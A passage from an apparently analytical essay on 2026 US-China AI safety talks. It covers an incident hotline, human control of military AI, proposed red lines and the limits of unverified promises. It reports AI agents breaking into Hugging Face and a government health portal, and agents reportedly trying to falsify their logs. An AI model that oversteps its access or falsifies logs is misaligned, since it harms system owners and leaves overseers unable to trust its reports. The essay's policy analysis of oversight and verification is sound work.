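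The two governments described the agreement in slightly different words. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* noted that the Chinese foreign ministry's account still called it AI. In the same article, the investor Stephen Wu asked who would be at each end of the line and whether the text defined an "incident", which might mean a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash.

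Both sides said they wanted the next round to be more concrete. On 10 November Bessent said that the two countries would share methods for testing models and set up a direct channel for alerts, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by 玉渊谭天, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, listed likely topics, including common risk grades and rules on which incidents a government must report, how quickly, and what happens if it doesn't.

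Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's Xinhua news agency, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), reported only that Xi had called for AI to remain "under human control". Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

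The official dialogue was to follow on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. In early December, public reports did not make clear whether the session had taken place or what it had produced. Because the talks are part of the trade negotiations, a dispute over another issue could stall them. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the things that could test the two countries' détente.

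### Same words, different machines

The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* reports that Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, warned before the Shenzhen meeting that the United States and China could use identical language about "human control" to justify different levels of machine autonomy. Jiang urged them to define "meaningful human control" together.

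Bessent's account leaves plenty of room for this. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asked whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. If an AI system proposed 600 targets during an eight-hour shift, one army might have an officer approve the complete list in the morning, while another might have an officer confirm each target, with 48 seconds for each. Both could truthfully say that a human was involved. An agreed definition could require, for example, that an officer see the evidence for each target and have a minimum time to reject it. Such a rule would be specific enough to check, but a foreign inspector would have to sit in the command post to do so.

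Jiang also wants explicit red lines that bar AI from ever deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and that protect energy, finance and healthcare networks. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution in Washington, who took part in the same unofficial dialogue, proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure.

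Liu Chong is more doubtful about red lines. He directs a technology and strategy centre at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is linked to the ministry whose head, Chen Yixin, had warned about Mythos. According to 최, a Beijing correspondent for the Korean news agency Newspim who cited the South China Morning Post, Liu argues that AI changes too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. He would have the two countries adjust their responses as risks change. They would start by agreeing on terms that governments, companies and researchers all understand, including:

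- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- when developers should slow or stop training

Under Liu's proposal, neither country would have to copy the other's industrial policy or share its models' weights, and the arrangement would continue even if their competition got worse. This resembles publishing one body of evidence and letting each party choose its own limit, but it would also require the two governments to agree on when training should stop. That depends on how much risk is tolerable, and they could disagree about that even if they agreed on the word "dangerous". Liu also wants American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, since many of their best models are closed. The US government could reasonably ask what Chinese companies would disclose in return.

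Jiang's and Liu's ideas probably suit different problems. A rule that no machine may launch a nuclear weapon won't go out of date when models improve, because it bans an act. A limit on a model's score in a hacking test might be obsolete within a year, so response levels that the two sides revise regularly make more sense there. Revising them would require regular meetings, and so far the only official places for these are the incident channel and the dialogue.

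### Can promises help without verification?

Lonergan (2026) argues in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that nobody should judge the September agreement as arms control, since it has no verification or enforcement and limits neither country's AI. She treats the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. The United States and the Soviet Union used such measures during the Cold War.

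The case for shared safety evidence is strongest when a misunderstanding would hurt both sides. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an agent had entered a Chinese power company's network instead, Beijing might have had to decide quickly whether Washington had ordered it. OpenAI and the American government would both have wanted to explain what had happened, so no inspector would have had to force them to.

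But a government that had ordered the attack would also call it an accident. Suppose Beijing thinks there is an 80% chance that an intrusion was accidental. If Washington would phone to claim an accident after every real accident and after 90% of deliberate attacks, the call raises Beijing's estimate only to 82%. If Washington also sends the agent's logs and shuts the agent down, which it would always do after an accident but might do after only 10% of deliberate attacks, the estimate rises to 98%. A hotline is therefore much more useful if the two sides agree beforehand on what evidence comes with the call. The logs would need protection because they could expose a company's secrets and because agents might falsify them, as the agents at Hugging Face reportedly tried to do.

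The channel also has to be fast. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested one possible trigger, an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as a hospital shutdown. Triolo's trigger is easier to establish, because unauthorised access is mostly a matter of fact, while officials could argue for days about whether harm is serious.

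Existing reporting rules are too slow, since even California's shortest deadline is 24 hours and the experts in the Brookings dialogue imagined leaders with minutes to decide. The Chinese side may be slow too. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that Chinese officials refused to answer American calls when a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. She wrote that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have settled on a response, which can take days.

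Promises of restraint are more exposed to cheating. Suppose breaking a limit is worth G to a state, getting caught costs it L, and it gets caught with probability d. If it keeps the gain even when caught, cheating pays whenever

G > dL

Even without inspectors, states have some chance of catching violations, because governments spy on each other. If spies alone would catch 40% of violations, as in the earlier example, the penalty must be at least 2.5 times the gain from cheating to deter it. Whistleblowers and interviews could raise the detection rate to 79%, and a penalty of about 1.3 times the gain would then be enough. A voluntary list usually has no penalty beyond embarrassment, so a state that expects a large military advantage from cheating has little reason to comply, and neither does a rival that suspects this. The companies' Seoul promises weakened in a similar way when Anthropic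 decided that stopping alone would only let less careful developers take the lead.

The Shenzhen understanding includes both kinds of promise. Neither government is likely to want a machine to start a nuclear war, so each would probably keep that promise without being watched. On the battlefield, though, an army that waits for a human loses some speed, and Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army hopes to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries. The six layers would not help much, since they track large computing jobs, not who approves a strike. An army could remove the human by changing a software setting, and the other side might not find out until a war.

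Critics can also argue that unverified agreements reassure the public while changing nothing, which is a real problem if governments stop there. But Baker and colleagues want pilot projects and attempts to break the verification equipment before anyone relies on it, and rivals who never meet can't easily run those together. Exchanging testing methods would be a modest start. Even the American, British and Singaporean institutes, which trusted each other from the beginning, had to share their code to discover that faulty software had lowered Singapore's score.
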